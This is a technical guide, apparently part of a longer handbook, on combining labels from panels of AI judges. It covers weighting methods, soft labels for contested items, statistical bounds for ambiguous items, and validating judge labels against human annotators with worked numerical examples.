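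| Round | Estimated accuracy of judge 1 | Estimated accuracy of judges 2 and 3 | Probability given to the pair's label when judge 1 dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | above 0.999 |
| Truth | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

After three rounds, the two weak judges look perfect and the strong one looks barely better than chance. The final labels are right 60% of the time, but the method assigns near certainty to all of them. More rounds or more items voted on by the same three judges would not help. Checking the judges against a hundred reference labels would reveal the mistake, since the strong judge (judge 1) would match about 90 of them and each weak judge about 60.

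Real judges are seldom this similar, but Balasubramanian and colleagues warn that ignoring dependence between judges can produce confidently incorrect predictions.

### What later methods add

Newer methods use information that Dawid–Skene does not. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) adds the text of the item. It trains a small language model to read each item and estimate the probability of each answer, while also estimating how often each judge votes "yes" when the correct answer is yes and "no" when it is no. Training uses the judges' votes as targets, so the method needs only a few hundred reference labels, for choosing its settings. An extra term in the training stops overconfident judges from gaining too much weight. The final label combines the small model's estimate with the judges' votes, weighted by skill.

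Sun and colleagues tested two sets of judges, one with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and one with roughly 70 billion each. The judges had to spot invented content in dialogue (HaluEval), recognise truthful answers (TruthfulQA) and predict people's preferences (Chatbot Arena). The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Task and size of judges | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | SkillAggregation |
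|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, smaller | 76.2 | 76.8 | 81.1 |
| HaluEval, larger | 80.8 | 80.9 | 84.8 |
| TruthfulQA, smaller | 67.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| TruthfulQA, larger | 83.6 | 84.1 | 84.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, smaller | 63.9 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, larger | 70.6 | 70.6 | 70.7 |

The only large gains are on HaluEval. With the smaller judges, simply training the small model on the majority labels produced more than half of that gain, evidently because the text contained clues that the judges had missed. On Chatbot Arena, asking the smaller judges about each pair in both orders raised the majority vote's accuracy from 63.9% to 66.3%, a larger gain than any of the weighting methods produced. SkillAggregation still assumes that the judges err independently once the item and its correct label are known, and Sun and colleagues list correlated errors as an unsolved problem.

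CARE, a method by Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), deals with *confounders*, which are influences other than quality that affect many judges at once, such as a shared liking for long answers. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes another way to weight judges' ratings without human labels, describes CARE as splitting the table of ratings into a low-rank part and a sparse part. In general, a low-rank part holds the variation that a few common factors can explain, and a sparse part holds a small number of remaining effects. Kohli reports that an earlier version of CARE reduced aggregation error by up to 25%. The hard step in any such method is deciding which common factor is quality, because a shared preference for length can produce the same pattern of agreement.

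The method of Balasubramanian and colleagues, mentioned earlier, models how judges' votes depend on one another. If that dependence is the same whichever label is correct, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with the weights adjusted for correlation. If it changes with the correct label, the rule must also account for pairs of votes. For example, if two judges tend to wrongly flag the same items, their votes should count for less when both flag an item than when both clear it.

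#### Separating ambiguity from order effects

*BayesJudge* (October 2026) combines votes from people and models on pairs of responses, and tries to separate three reasons for a split. Each pair has a preference strength θ and an ambiguity level τ, which determine the probabilities of the three possible verdicts:

A : tie : B = e^θ : e^τ : e^(−θ)

Each human rater has a confusion matrix, as in Dawid–Skene. Each AI judge has a position bias β, which is added to θ, the log-odds of favouring A without the bias, when A comes first and subtracted when A comes second. Suppose a judge would favour A over B at odds of 9 to 1 with A first and 1 to 1 with A second. Under the model, the difference is due to position, and the unbiased odds are √(9 × 1) = 3 to 1. A team that used only one order could not tell a strong preference from a strong bias. Judges return verdicts, not odds, so the team has to estimate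 the bias from many pairs.

Estimating ambiguity requires a "tie" option for a similar reason. When people must choose, a 60 to 40 split could mean that none of them would have called a tie, or that half would have, with the rest divided 30 to 20. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, forcing a choice made the error in the estimated ambiguity about ten times as large.

The method was tested on SummEval, a set of rated summaries, by hiding one person's labels and predicting them from the other people's labels and GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in both orders. It predicted the three experts' labels correctly 65.3% of the time, compared with 44.8% for a majority vote. For the five crowd workers, it was correct 42.3% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the majority vote. Adding the model's votes moved the combined verdict towards the experts' idea of a good summary and away from the crowd workers'.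 A team has to decide whose judgement the labels should represent before it can call either result better.

*BayesJudge*'s uncertainty about a pair was moderately correlated with human disagreement, at 0.40. Position is the only bias of AI judges that it models.

#### Weights from a few labelled items

*JudgeFolio* (Wang, December 2026) treats judges like investments. A judge's return on an item is its score, 1 for a right vote and 0 for a wrong one, minus the score expected from guessing. The method chooses weights that maximise the panel's *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Judges that err together increase the standard deviation, which lowers the ratio. For equally good and equally correlated judges, the ratio grows with the square root of the effective number of votes.

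In the example with two copies, judge 1 would get more than ten times the weight of the other two combined if the true accuracies were known. But a few labelled items are not enough to measure each judge's skill and every correlation, so Wang starts with estimates from earlier tasks and relies on them less as the number of labelled items grows. The starting estimate of skill uses only the part of a judge's past accuracy that its agreement with the majority doesn't explain.

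The study used 30 judges, 197 earlier tasks and 35 test tasks. A simplified version, JudgeFolio-1, has weights that a formula gives directly.

| Labelled items | Result |
|---|---|
| 5, 10 or 20 | JudgeFolio-1 matches one-coin weighting with 38–43% fewer labels |
| Up to 50 | The simplified and full versions perform about equally |
| 100 | The full version makes 11.5% fewer errors than equal weights |
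| 200 or more | The full version has a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than the simplified one |

JudgeFolio's closest competitor was *one-coin weighting*, which gives each judge a weight based on a single accuracy figure. JudgeFolio-1 beat it by a statistically significant margin at 17 of 19 labelling budgets, while the full version did so at only 5. Both versions significantly beat equal weights, the best single judge and Dawid–Skene at every budget.

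An 11.5% reduction in errors is modest, lowering an error rate of 20% to 17.7%. The effect on rankings was much larger. A few wrong labels can change the order of models that are close together. With 100 labelled items, the models' ranking under the combined labels had a rank correlation of 0.639 with their true ranking, compared with 0.310 under equal weights.

### How much of the gap better methods close

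Kohli measured how close different ways of combining votes could bring the nine-judge panel with about two effective votes to the accuracy that independent judges would reach. The methods were Dawid–Skene, weighting each judge by its accuracy, and weighting judges to minimise correlated error. The last two methods used the correct labels to set the weights, with the data split so that no item influenced its own result.

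| Method | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Independent judges (predicted) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting on αNLI, and Kohli bases the summary that established methods close at most 11% on this result. Weighting by correlation closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on αNLI, so Kohli excludes it from that summary as unstable.

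Weighting votes by accuracy could hardly have changed the labels on MNLI. The judges' accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%, so the five weakest judges together still outweighed the four strongest. Weighting could change the outcome only where the vote was tied, which happened on 11 of the 1,000 items. MNLI is therefore a poor test of what weighting can do when judges differ widely in accuracy.

Most of the later results are compatible with Kohli's. If JudgeFolio's 11.5% reduction in errors carried over to Kohli's four datasets, it would close between 12% and 18% of the gap, a little more than the standard methods do. Kohli's correlation weights also minimise only correlated error, whereas JudgeFolio's Sharpe ratio takes the judges' skill into account as well. SkillAggregation's gain on HaluEval came partly from using the text of the items, which adds information that the votes don't contain.

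Balasubramanian and colleagues report an improvement of 7 to 10 points over a weighted majority, which is harder to reconcile with Kohli's view that the votes are the bottleneck. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit but didn't test any of them. The tasks and panels differed, and a method that models dependence can help more when a few judges duplicate each other's votes than when all nine tend to make the same errors. Without a comparison on the same votes, the size of the difference remains unexplained.

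A weighted vote can only produce a label that at least one judge chose, so it cannot be correct on the 51 of Kohli's MNLI items where every judge was wrong. A team should start with a majority vote and switch to a weighted method only if it does better on held-out reference labels.

### When to keep soft labels

A team should keep vote shares when a split reflects defensible differences and someone will use the information. Training a model on a hard label for the parachute item, for instance, would teach it to answer confidently a question that divided people 50 to 50. Shares also matter when the dataset will be used to test other judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that when human raters disagree, judges of code summaries and commit messages often appear to match or surpass people if they are scored against one pooled human label. Pooling removes the differences between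 raters, so a judge close to the raters' average can match the label better than the raters match each other.

A hard label is better when judges disagree because some of them made errors. If five judges get a sum right and four get it wrong, recording 0.56 for the correct answer would treat the four errors as legitimate differences of opinion.

The panel's vote shares are a poor estimate of the human label distribution, as Li and colleagues found with their 32 judges. A team that needs the human distribution should collect several human labels for each item in a sample and check how well the panel's shares match them. If the match is poor, the team can still store the votes to show how the panel divided, under a name that identifies them as model votes.

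### Contested terms

A soft label doesn't help when every judge adopts the same reading of a disputed word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people normally decide what the term means. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even after a team has chosen emotional harm, it is unclear where that begins.

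Gur-Arieh and colleagues' argument applies to datasets in three steps. A model has to choose a reading of "toxic" to label a post. The label then appears as a fact, with no sign that the model chose a reading. Later analyses and models treat the labels as ground truth, so the first reading becomes the standard one and gets harder to revisit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this last step *interpretive lock-in*.

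Agreement between judges does not change the argument, and may make matters worse. In an experiment by He and colleagues, several judge models applied Anthropic's rules for its models to the same scenarios. On a rule about humanity's benefit, the judges disagreed in 85% of scenarios. The researchers propose refining the rules or restricting how judges may interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that the disagreement reflects reasonable moral differences, and that unanimous judges would have been more troubling because they would have created a false consensus.

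The paper is conceptual, and its examples don't show how often labelled datasets cause this harm. It also accepts that models often have to apply a single meaning to be useful. The objection is strongest when a codebook leaves the definition of "toxic" to the judges. A codebook with a narrow definition avoids much of the objection, since identifiable people chose that definition and others can read and dispute it.

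A team should decide for itself what contested terms mean and name the labels accordingly, for example "contains a slur" instead of "toxic". If it prefers not to decide, it can label each reading separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish cases that fall between two categories from cases that fit none. Recording both as "undecided" hides this difference, even though the first kind needs a clearer boundary and the second needs a new category.

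### Statistics that allow for ambiguous items

Undecided items make it harder to calculate a figure for the whole dataset, such as the share of positive items. Dropping them is justified only if they resemble the rest, and counting them all as negative makes theouput biased downwards. Nakamura and colleagues instead report a range that covers every possible way of labelling them.

Let *Y* be 1 for a positive item and 0 for a negative one. The positive share of *N* items is

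θ = (1/*N*) Σ *Y*

Now let *A* be 1 for an ambiguous item and 0 for a clear one. The sum then splits into two parts:

θ = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *A*)*Y* + (1/*N*) Σ *A* *Y*

The first part contains only clear items, whose recorded labels can be used. In the second part, each *Y* could be 0 or 1. If all the ambiguous items are negative, the second part is 0. If they are all positive, it equals their share of the dataset. Therefore

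positive share of clear items in the whole dataset ≤ θ ≤ the same figure + share of ambiguous items

If 100 of 1,000 items are ambiguous and 540 of the other 900 are positive, the positive share lies between 0.54 and 0.64. The range is always as wide as the share of ambiguous items, so it gives little information when most of a dataset is ambiguous.

Reading all 1,000 items to find the ambiguous ones would defeat the purpose of using AI judges. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use disagreement between models as a first guess and have people check a random sample. Write *Â* for the guess, and suppose that each item has a probability π of being checked. Unchecked items keep the value *Â*. Checked items get

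*Â* + (*A* − *Â*) / π

Suppose the panel flags 150 of the 1,000 items and people check a random 200, so π = 0.2. In this sample, they find 14 flagged items that are actually clear and 4 ambiguous items that the panel missed. Each mistake in the sample stands for five in the dataset, so the estimated number of ambiguous items is 150 + 5 × (4 − 14) = 100.

The lower end of the range needs the same correction. If 515 of the unflagged items, 7 of the 14 false alarms and 2 of the 4 missed items have a positive label, the estimate is 515 + 5 × (7 − 2) = 540. The range is again 0.54 to 0.64, but both ends are now estimates. The estimate of 100 ambiguous items has a standard error of about 19, so the team should widen the range to allow for sampling error.

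Nakamura and colleagues advise checkers to mark an item as ambiguous when they are unsure whether it is. Marking a clear item as ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary, but missing an ambiguous item can make the range too narrow to contain the true value.

The basic version of the bounds also assumes that the recorded labels of clear items are correct. This is a strong assumption for AI judges, and an appendix to the paper relaxes it. If the panel had labelled 30 clear negative items as positive, the correct range in the example would have been 0.51 to 0.61.

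## Checking the labels against people

People have to label some of the items too, because votes alone can't reveal errors the judges share. They should label a random sample to estimate how accurate the panel is, and the items most likely to be wrong if the aim is to correct as many labels as possible.

### Random and targeted samples

Suppose a panel labels 10,000 items with these results:

| Votes | Items | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
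|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 7,000 | 350 | 95% |
| Split | 3,000 | 1,050 | 65% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,400 | 86% |

Reviewers find an error in about one in three split items but only one in 20 unanimous ones, so it makes sense to correct the split items first. But if the team checks 200 split items and treats them as typical, it will report an accuracy of about 65%, when the accuracy of the whole dataset is 86%. If it corrects all 3,000 split items and assumes the rest are right, it will miss 350 errors in the unanimous items, which are the most likely to be systematic because every judge made them.

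One sample can serve both purposes if the team weights the results. With 100 unanimous and 100 split items, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86. Its standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 for a simple random sample of 200, and reviewers correct more split items. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling by group to check labels for search results.

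*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, used two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, to assess 3,000 responses. The judges disagreed on 252. Without seeing their verdicts, one of the researchers labelled all 252 and another 252 on which the judges agreed. DeepSeek matched the researcher on about three fifths of the disputed responses and on 91.4% overall, after weighting each group by its share of the 3,000 responses. Without weighting, the overall figure would have been about 77%.

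The same figures imply that DeepSeek differed from the researcher on nearly 6% of the responses on which the judges agreed. The judges agreed on so many responses that these contained about three fifths of DeepSeek's errors, so reviewing only the disputed responses would have missed most of the errors.

Labels that nothing has flagged can be less accurate than expected. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic verifier checked whether citations were real, and a judge reviewed some of its decisions. The combined system matched 96% of hand-checked labels in the first validation, but this didn't rule out the possibility that the judge called everything real, so the researchers hand-checked 150 more citations, including extra fabricated ones. When the judge overruled the verifier and called a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. The judge never saw the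 citations that the verifier had passed as real, and only 12 of the 20 checked from that group were real. The estimate from 20 items is rough, with an interval from 39% to 78%, but the result was bad enough that the researchers ran the judge on that group too.

A random sample can also be misleading if it contains few items with the rare label. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can replace people in checking BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But the majority had rejected only 5.5% of the pairs, so a checker that approved every pair would have agreed with it on about 94.5%. The models found only 9% to 20% of the rejected pairs, while a single person found 47%. A team should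 therefore report accuracy for each label and add items likely to have the rare label, again with weights.

Reviewers should record their own label before they see the panel's. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. In a random sample, this would make the panel look more accurate than it is. Reviewers of hard items can read the judges' reasons afterwards, since these may include something the reviewers missed.

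The team should also keep the random sample separate from the items it used to choose judges or improve the prompt. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the evalstats software package, gives the same advice.

### The alternative annotator test

An accuracy of 86% is hard to interpret without knowing how well another person would have done. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a judge with individual people. The test needs at least three people to label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items. It can also be applied to a panel by using the panel's combined label in place of a single judge's.

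1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the judge, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out.
3. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. Both get a point for a tie.
4. Average the points over all items to get one rate for the judge and one for the person.
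5. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin ε. The team chooses the margin in advance to reflect how much more human labels cost.
6. Repeat this for every person and correct the results for the number of tests.
7. Accept the judge if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose Ana labels a comment toxic, while Ben, Carla and the judge label it not toxic. With Ana left out, the judge matches both remaining people and Ana matches neither, so only the judge gets a point. With Ben left out, the judge and Ben each match Carla but not Ana, so both get a point. The same happens with Carla left out.

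Over 100 items, the judge might do strictly better than Ana on 15, worse on 12 and equally well on 73. Its rate is then 0.88 and hers is 0.85. With a margin of 0.1, the test statistic is

*t* = (0.85 − 0.88 − 0.1) / 0.052 ≈ −2.5

which is significant (*p* ≈ 0.007), so the judge beats Ana. Without the margin, *t* would be about −0.6 and the judge would not pass. The choice of margin can therefore decide the outcome. With three people, the judge has to beat at least two.

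Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one technique. This count is generous because trying many combinations raises the chance that one passes by luck. A team that picks its judge this way should repeat the test on new items. The models were from the same generation as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

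Passing shows that the judge can stand in for another person from the same group, allowing for the margin, but not that the labels are correct. If all the annotators overlook the same mistake in a proof, a judge that also overlooks it will match them better than one that finds it. Weak annotators also make the test easier. If they all guess at random, any judge will match them about as often as they match each other, so with enough items it will pass because of the margin.

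A single annotator may also be too low a standard. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A judge with 80% accuracy could therefore pass the test and still produce worse labels than the majority vote of the three people it replaces. The test also averages over items, so a judge can pass while consistently mislabelling a small but important category.

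### When different people label different items

Crowd workers often label only a few items each, so no three people have labelled the whole sample. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests. Their test, which Calderon and Reichart helped to develop, requires at least three human labels per item, but different people can label different items.

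The test repeatedly draws a random set of items with replacement and three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per item with the judge's and calculates alpha again. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%:

alpha with the judge > alpha without it − 0.1 × (1 − alpha without it)

For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, it has to stay above 0.56 with the judge included. The judge passes if this holds in about 95% of the draws. The margin is smaller with more than three labels per item, because replacing one label has less effect.

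In simulations, about 100 items were often enough. On real data, Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Success depended mainly on the dataset, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2, to guard against annotators who are close to guessing. Like its predecessor, the test can't detect errors that people and the judge share. A judge can also pass despite disagreeing with a minority of annotators, so the team may need to run the test separately for each group.

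Many projects have even less overlap between human annotators. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of equipment listed in car adverts, two people had labelled only 108 tasks in common, while a model relabelled all 1,301. Kappa was 0.682 between the model and a person and 0.641 between two people, and the intervals overlapped. *Auto-Features* claims only that the model is as reliable as one more annotator. The two kappas come from different sets of tasks, so if the 108 shared tasks were harder than average, the comparison would make the model look better than it is.

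Too little overlap can easily lead to a wrong decision. Suppose two people agree on 80% of items and the panel agrees with a person on only 70%. If a team estimates both rates from the same number of items and they vary independently, the panel will look at least as good as a person:

| Items | Chance of the wrong conclusion |
|---|---|
| 20 | 29% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 6% |

The best way to allocate a limited number of human labels depends on the question. Three hundred labels can cover 100 items three times, which is enough to compare the panel with people, or 300 items once, which measures agreement with a single annotator more precisely. Li and colleagues, who compared 32 judges with human annotators, cite a result by Dorner and Hardt (2026) that when many labels are available, labelling new items can be better than relabelling existing ones, under particular assumptions about comparisons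 with two outcomes.

A reasonable plan is to collect three labels each for about 100 random items and spend the rest of the budget on single labels for other random items. The items with three labels should be random because relabelling only those that someone found difficult makes human agreement look too low, and the panel too good by comparison. Even this plan may be too expensive where experts are very scarce. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) presents SparseAlign, a validation method for old programming languages such as COBOL, which few people can still assess.

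### A fair human baseline for contested items

A judge can seem better than people when it is scored against their pooled label and they are scored against each other. Suppose that five people and a judge are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and err independently. Any two of the people agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. The majority of the five is right on 94%, so the judge agrees with it on 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.06 ≈ 76%. The judge gets a higher score than the people even though it is equally accurate. A sixth person of the same ability would also agree with the majority on 76% of items.

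*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* therefore compares judges with a *matched human baseline*. It leaves out each person in turn and measures how well that person agrees with the median rating of the others. The table shows how this baseline changes the results for two judges, with agreement measured by alpha for ordered ratings. Nine people rated the readability of code, and six rated how well commit messages (notes describing changes to code) explained what changed and why.

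| Judge and task | Judge with the pooled label | People with each other | Matched human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4, why it changed, most contested half | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

On readability and on why the code changed, the judges seem to beat people, but the matched baseline reverses both results. The reversal on readability is based on only 124 pieces of code and is not statistically significant. On the most contested messages, GPT-4's lead shrinks from 0.24 to an insignificant 0.06.

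Selecting contested items creates a second bias, because the raters whose disagreement put the items in the group are guaranteed to look unreliable there. On code summaries that all three raters had scored differently, GPT-4-turbo beat even the matched baseline by 0.43 when judging whether the content was adequate. To check how much the selection mattered, the researchers put a person in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to select the contested summaries. That person beat the baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries, so the model's apparent superiority came from the selection.

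Newer models gave similar results overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all scored below the matched baseline on code summaries, commit messages and readability. Each beat the best judge from the original studies in at most four of nine comparisons. Two systems that combine several agents scored above the baseline on readability, at 0.52 and 0.46, though not significantly, and one of them did very badly on commit messages. The researchers reused prompts written for the older judges, which may have lowered the newer models' scores.

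A judge can also agree with an expert about as often as two experts agree with each other, yet still mislabel items that the experts find clear. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge sorted models' replies to users who disagreed with them into four outcomes for the disputed claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts, which the paper takes as a sign that the distinction is hard for everyone. But the judge matched the experts on only 44.9% of the items where both experts chose the same outcome. The figure rose to 85.2% when the outcomes were reduced to whether the model kept or dropped its claim. The judge was therefore usable for the simpler label, but the four-outcome label was shown to be unreliable only by checking the judge on items where the experts agreed.

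### Passing uncertain items to a stronger judge or a person

An *escalation rule* accepts labels above a confidence threshold and sends the other items to a stronger model or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al., 2025) passes items along a chain of judges in a way that guarantees a level of agreement with people. However, leaving out uncertain items can bias a comparison between two models if the judge is unsure about one model's responses more often than the other's.

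*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for deciding when to consult a more expensive judge. JEV, a commercial judge, returns only a probability for each label. The rule accepts JEV's verdict if the highest probability is above a threshold, and otherwise asks GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much. On 1,610 pairs of responses, the rule sent 31% to GPT-6 Astra and was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 Astra for every pair, at 41% of the cost.

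How much a rule saves depends on the data. In a live test with 570 harder pairs, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The rule matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and so cut the cost by only a quarter.

In this system, people provided the labels for setting the threshold. Choosing the threshold that looked best on about 100 labels from the target data carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Li, Miao and colleagues reduced the risk to about 5% by instead using the lower end of a confidence interval, which allows for luck in a small sample.

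A threshold can't catch confident errors. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, about 5% of its verdicts still differed from the benchmarks' labels. Its confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Every model tested was confident but close to chance on prose without a reference answer. Adding cheap judges might not help. Li, Miao and colleagues cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) in which three other low-priced judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. People should therefore check a random sample of the accepted labels as well.

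*Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP* (Honnibal, 2026) describes a workflow for named entity recognition that passes some cases to people. Named entity recognition means marking names and other terms in a text and assigning each one a category. The software company Explosion tested the workflow on technologies mentioned in Hacker News posts and on people, organisations, products and places in the news.

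Three to five open models first mark the texts, and a coding assistant adds rules and word lists. A version of Dawid–Skene combines the results and gives each marked term a probability. People then answer yes-or-no questions about uncertain cases, the method runs again with their answers, and people review what remains uncertain. Their answers provide outside evidence about which models to trust, which can prevent two near-copies from outvoting a better judge.

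Before human review, the combined labels were as good as GPT-5.6 Sol's on one task and better on the other, at 1/25 of the running cost. After 10 to 20 minutes of human review of the uncertain cases, they had 50–60% fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. That time doesn't include setting up the project. The results are promising, but they come from two small datasets and from a company testing its own product.

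### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge can also make a small random sample of human labels go further. Suppose a team wants to know how often a model's answers are correct. It can average the judge's verdicts on all the answers, then add the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the sample:

estimate = average judge verdict + average (human verdict − judge verdict)

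The second part removes the judge's bias. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best possible gain is equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better for yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample. They also prove that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are. Under that condition, a judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

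The gain is often smaller. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge recognises 90% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Then ρ² is 0.39, so 100 human labels combined with the judge give at most the precision of 164 human labels alone. A judge that called every answer correct would also agree with people 90% of the time, but it would save no labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against using a judge when ρ² is below 0.2 (a kappa of about 0.43), where the gain is at most 25%.

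On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no verdicts from leading judges in 2024 more than doubled the value of human labels only when the model being tested was Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than the judges. On chatbot comparisons, using GPT-4 as a judge nearly doubled that value in some cases but never fully doubled it.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is substantially easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many errors as the model, the maximum gain rises to a factor of four. The limit also doesn't restrict how many items a panel can label, because the proof concerns the number of human labels needed to estimate an average without bias. Even if a panel labelled a million items, measuring the quality of a stronger model's answers would still take at least half as many human labels as without the panel.

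## Recording how the labels were made

Two teams label the same 1,000 pairs of responses with the same five judges. The first team reports a kappa of 0.60 and the second reports 0.48. The two responses in a pair each get about half the votes overall, so chance agreement is 50%, and the kappas correspond to raw agreement of 80% and 74%. Both teams name their judges and describe the same codebook. Any one of four differences that neither team recorded could explain the whole gap.

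| What differed | How agreement falls from 80% to 74% |
|---|---|
| Model update | One judge's provider updated it between the two runs. It now agrees with each of the other four on 65% of pairs, while the other six combinations of judges stay at 80%: (4 × 65 + 6 × 80) / 10 = 74 |
| Codebook edit | The second team deleted a sentence that settled a fifth of the pairs. Agreement on those drops to 50%: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 |
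| Presentation order | On 12% of pairs, every judge picks whichever response comes first. The first team gave all judges the same order, so they always agreed on these pairs. The second team shuffled the order for each judge, so they agreed half the time: 80 − 0.12 × 50 = 74 |
| Parsing rule | One reply in ten is unreadable. The first team asked again, but the second team's program filled in a random label. Both votes are readable 81% of the time: 0.81 × 80 + 0.19 × 50 ≈ 74 |

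The right conclusion depends on why the two kappas differ, which can't be determined from the kappas alone. If the presentation order caused the difference, position bias inflated the first team's figure. If the parsing rule caused it, the second team's figure is too low. If the codebook caused it, both figures are right, but they measure agreement on different tasks.

Benchmark scores have the same problem. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's LLaMA 65B, which had published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the *harness*, the program that runs a benchmark and scores the answers. Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face found this only after a lengthy investigation, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

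### A record for each vote

A team can avoid such investigations by storing the following with every vote.

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Item identifier | The dataset's own name for the item |
| Content hash | A short code calculated from the exact text, which changes if the text does |
| Codebook version | A version number that points to an archived copy |
| Model version and access date | The exact model name, the provider and the date of the call |
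| Full prompt | Everything the judge received |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, reasoning effort and output format |
| Presentation order | Which response came first |
| Run number | Which repeat of the call this was |
| Raw output | The judge's complete reply |
| Parsed vote | The label that the program extracted from the reply |
| Parse status | Readable, unreadable, refused, blocked or timed out, with the number of attempts |

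The codebook and the prompt template are the same for thousands of votes, so the team can store each version once and refer to it by number.

The content hash is useful alongside an identifier because identifiers can point to the wrong text. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, the official and new runs followed the same recipe but had no items in common, because the order of the rows had changed somewhere in the data-processing software. If the team had matched items by row number, it would have compared scores for different questions.

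Batzner and colleagues calculate the hash from the input and the reference answer. For a labelling project, it is better to leave out the reference label, because correcting it would change the hash and make the item look new. When items are pairs of responses, each response should have its own hash, so that the pair still matches if the order of the responses changes.

The access date matters because a provider can update a model without changing its name. For open models, the team should also record the software that ran the model, since the same weights can produce different outputs on different systems.

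Storing the prompt the team wrote may not be enough. According to Together AI's *evaluations reference*, the company's service adds its own output-format instruction to the judge's prompt, so a second team that sent the original prompt directly to the same model would be running a different configuration. The service also keeps separate counts of valid verdicts and replies it can't parse, and a labelling project should do the same.

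Saving the raw output lets researchers find parsing errors later. In the HELM comparison, the official records for one reasoning task contained empty answers from the model Pythia, all scored as zero. The new run produced actual answers, which scored low but above zero. In a table of scores alone, the empty answers would have looked like wrong ones.

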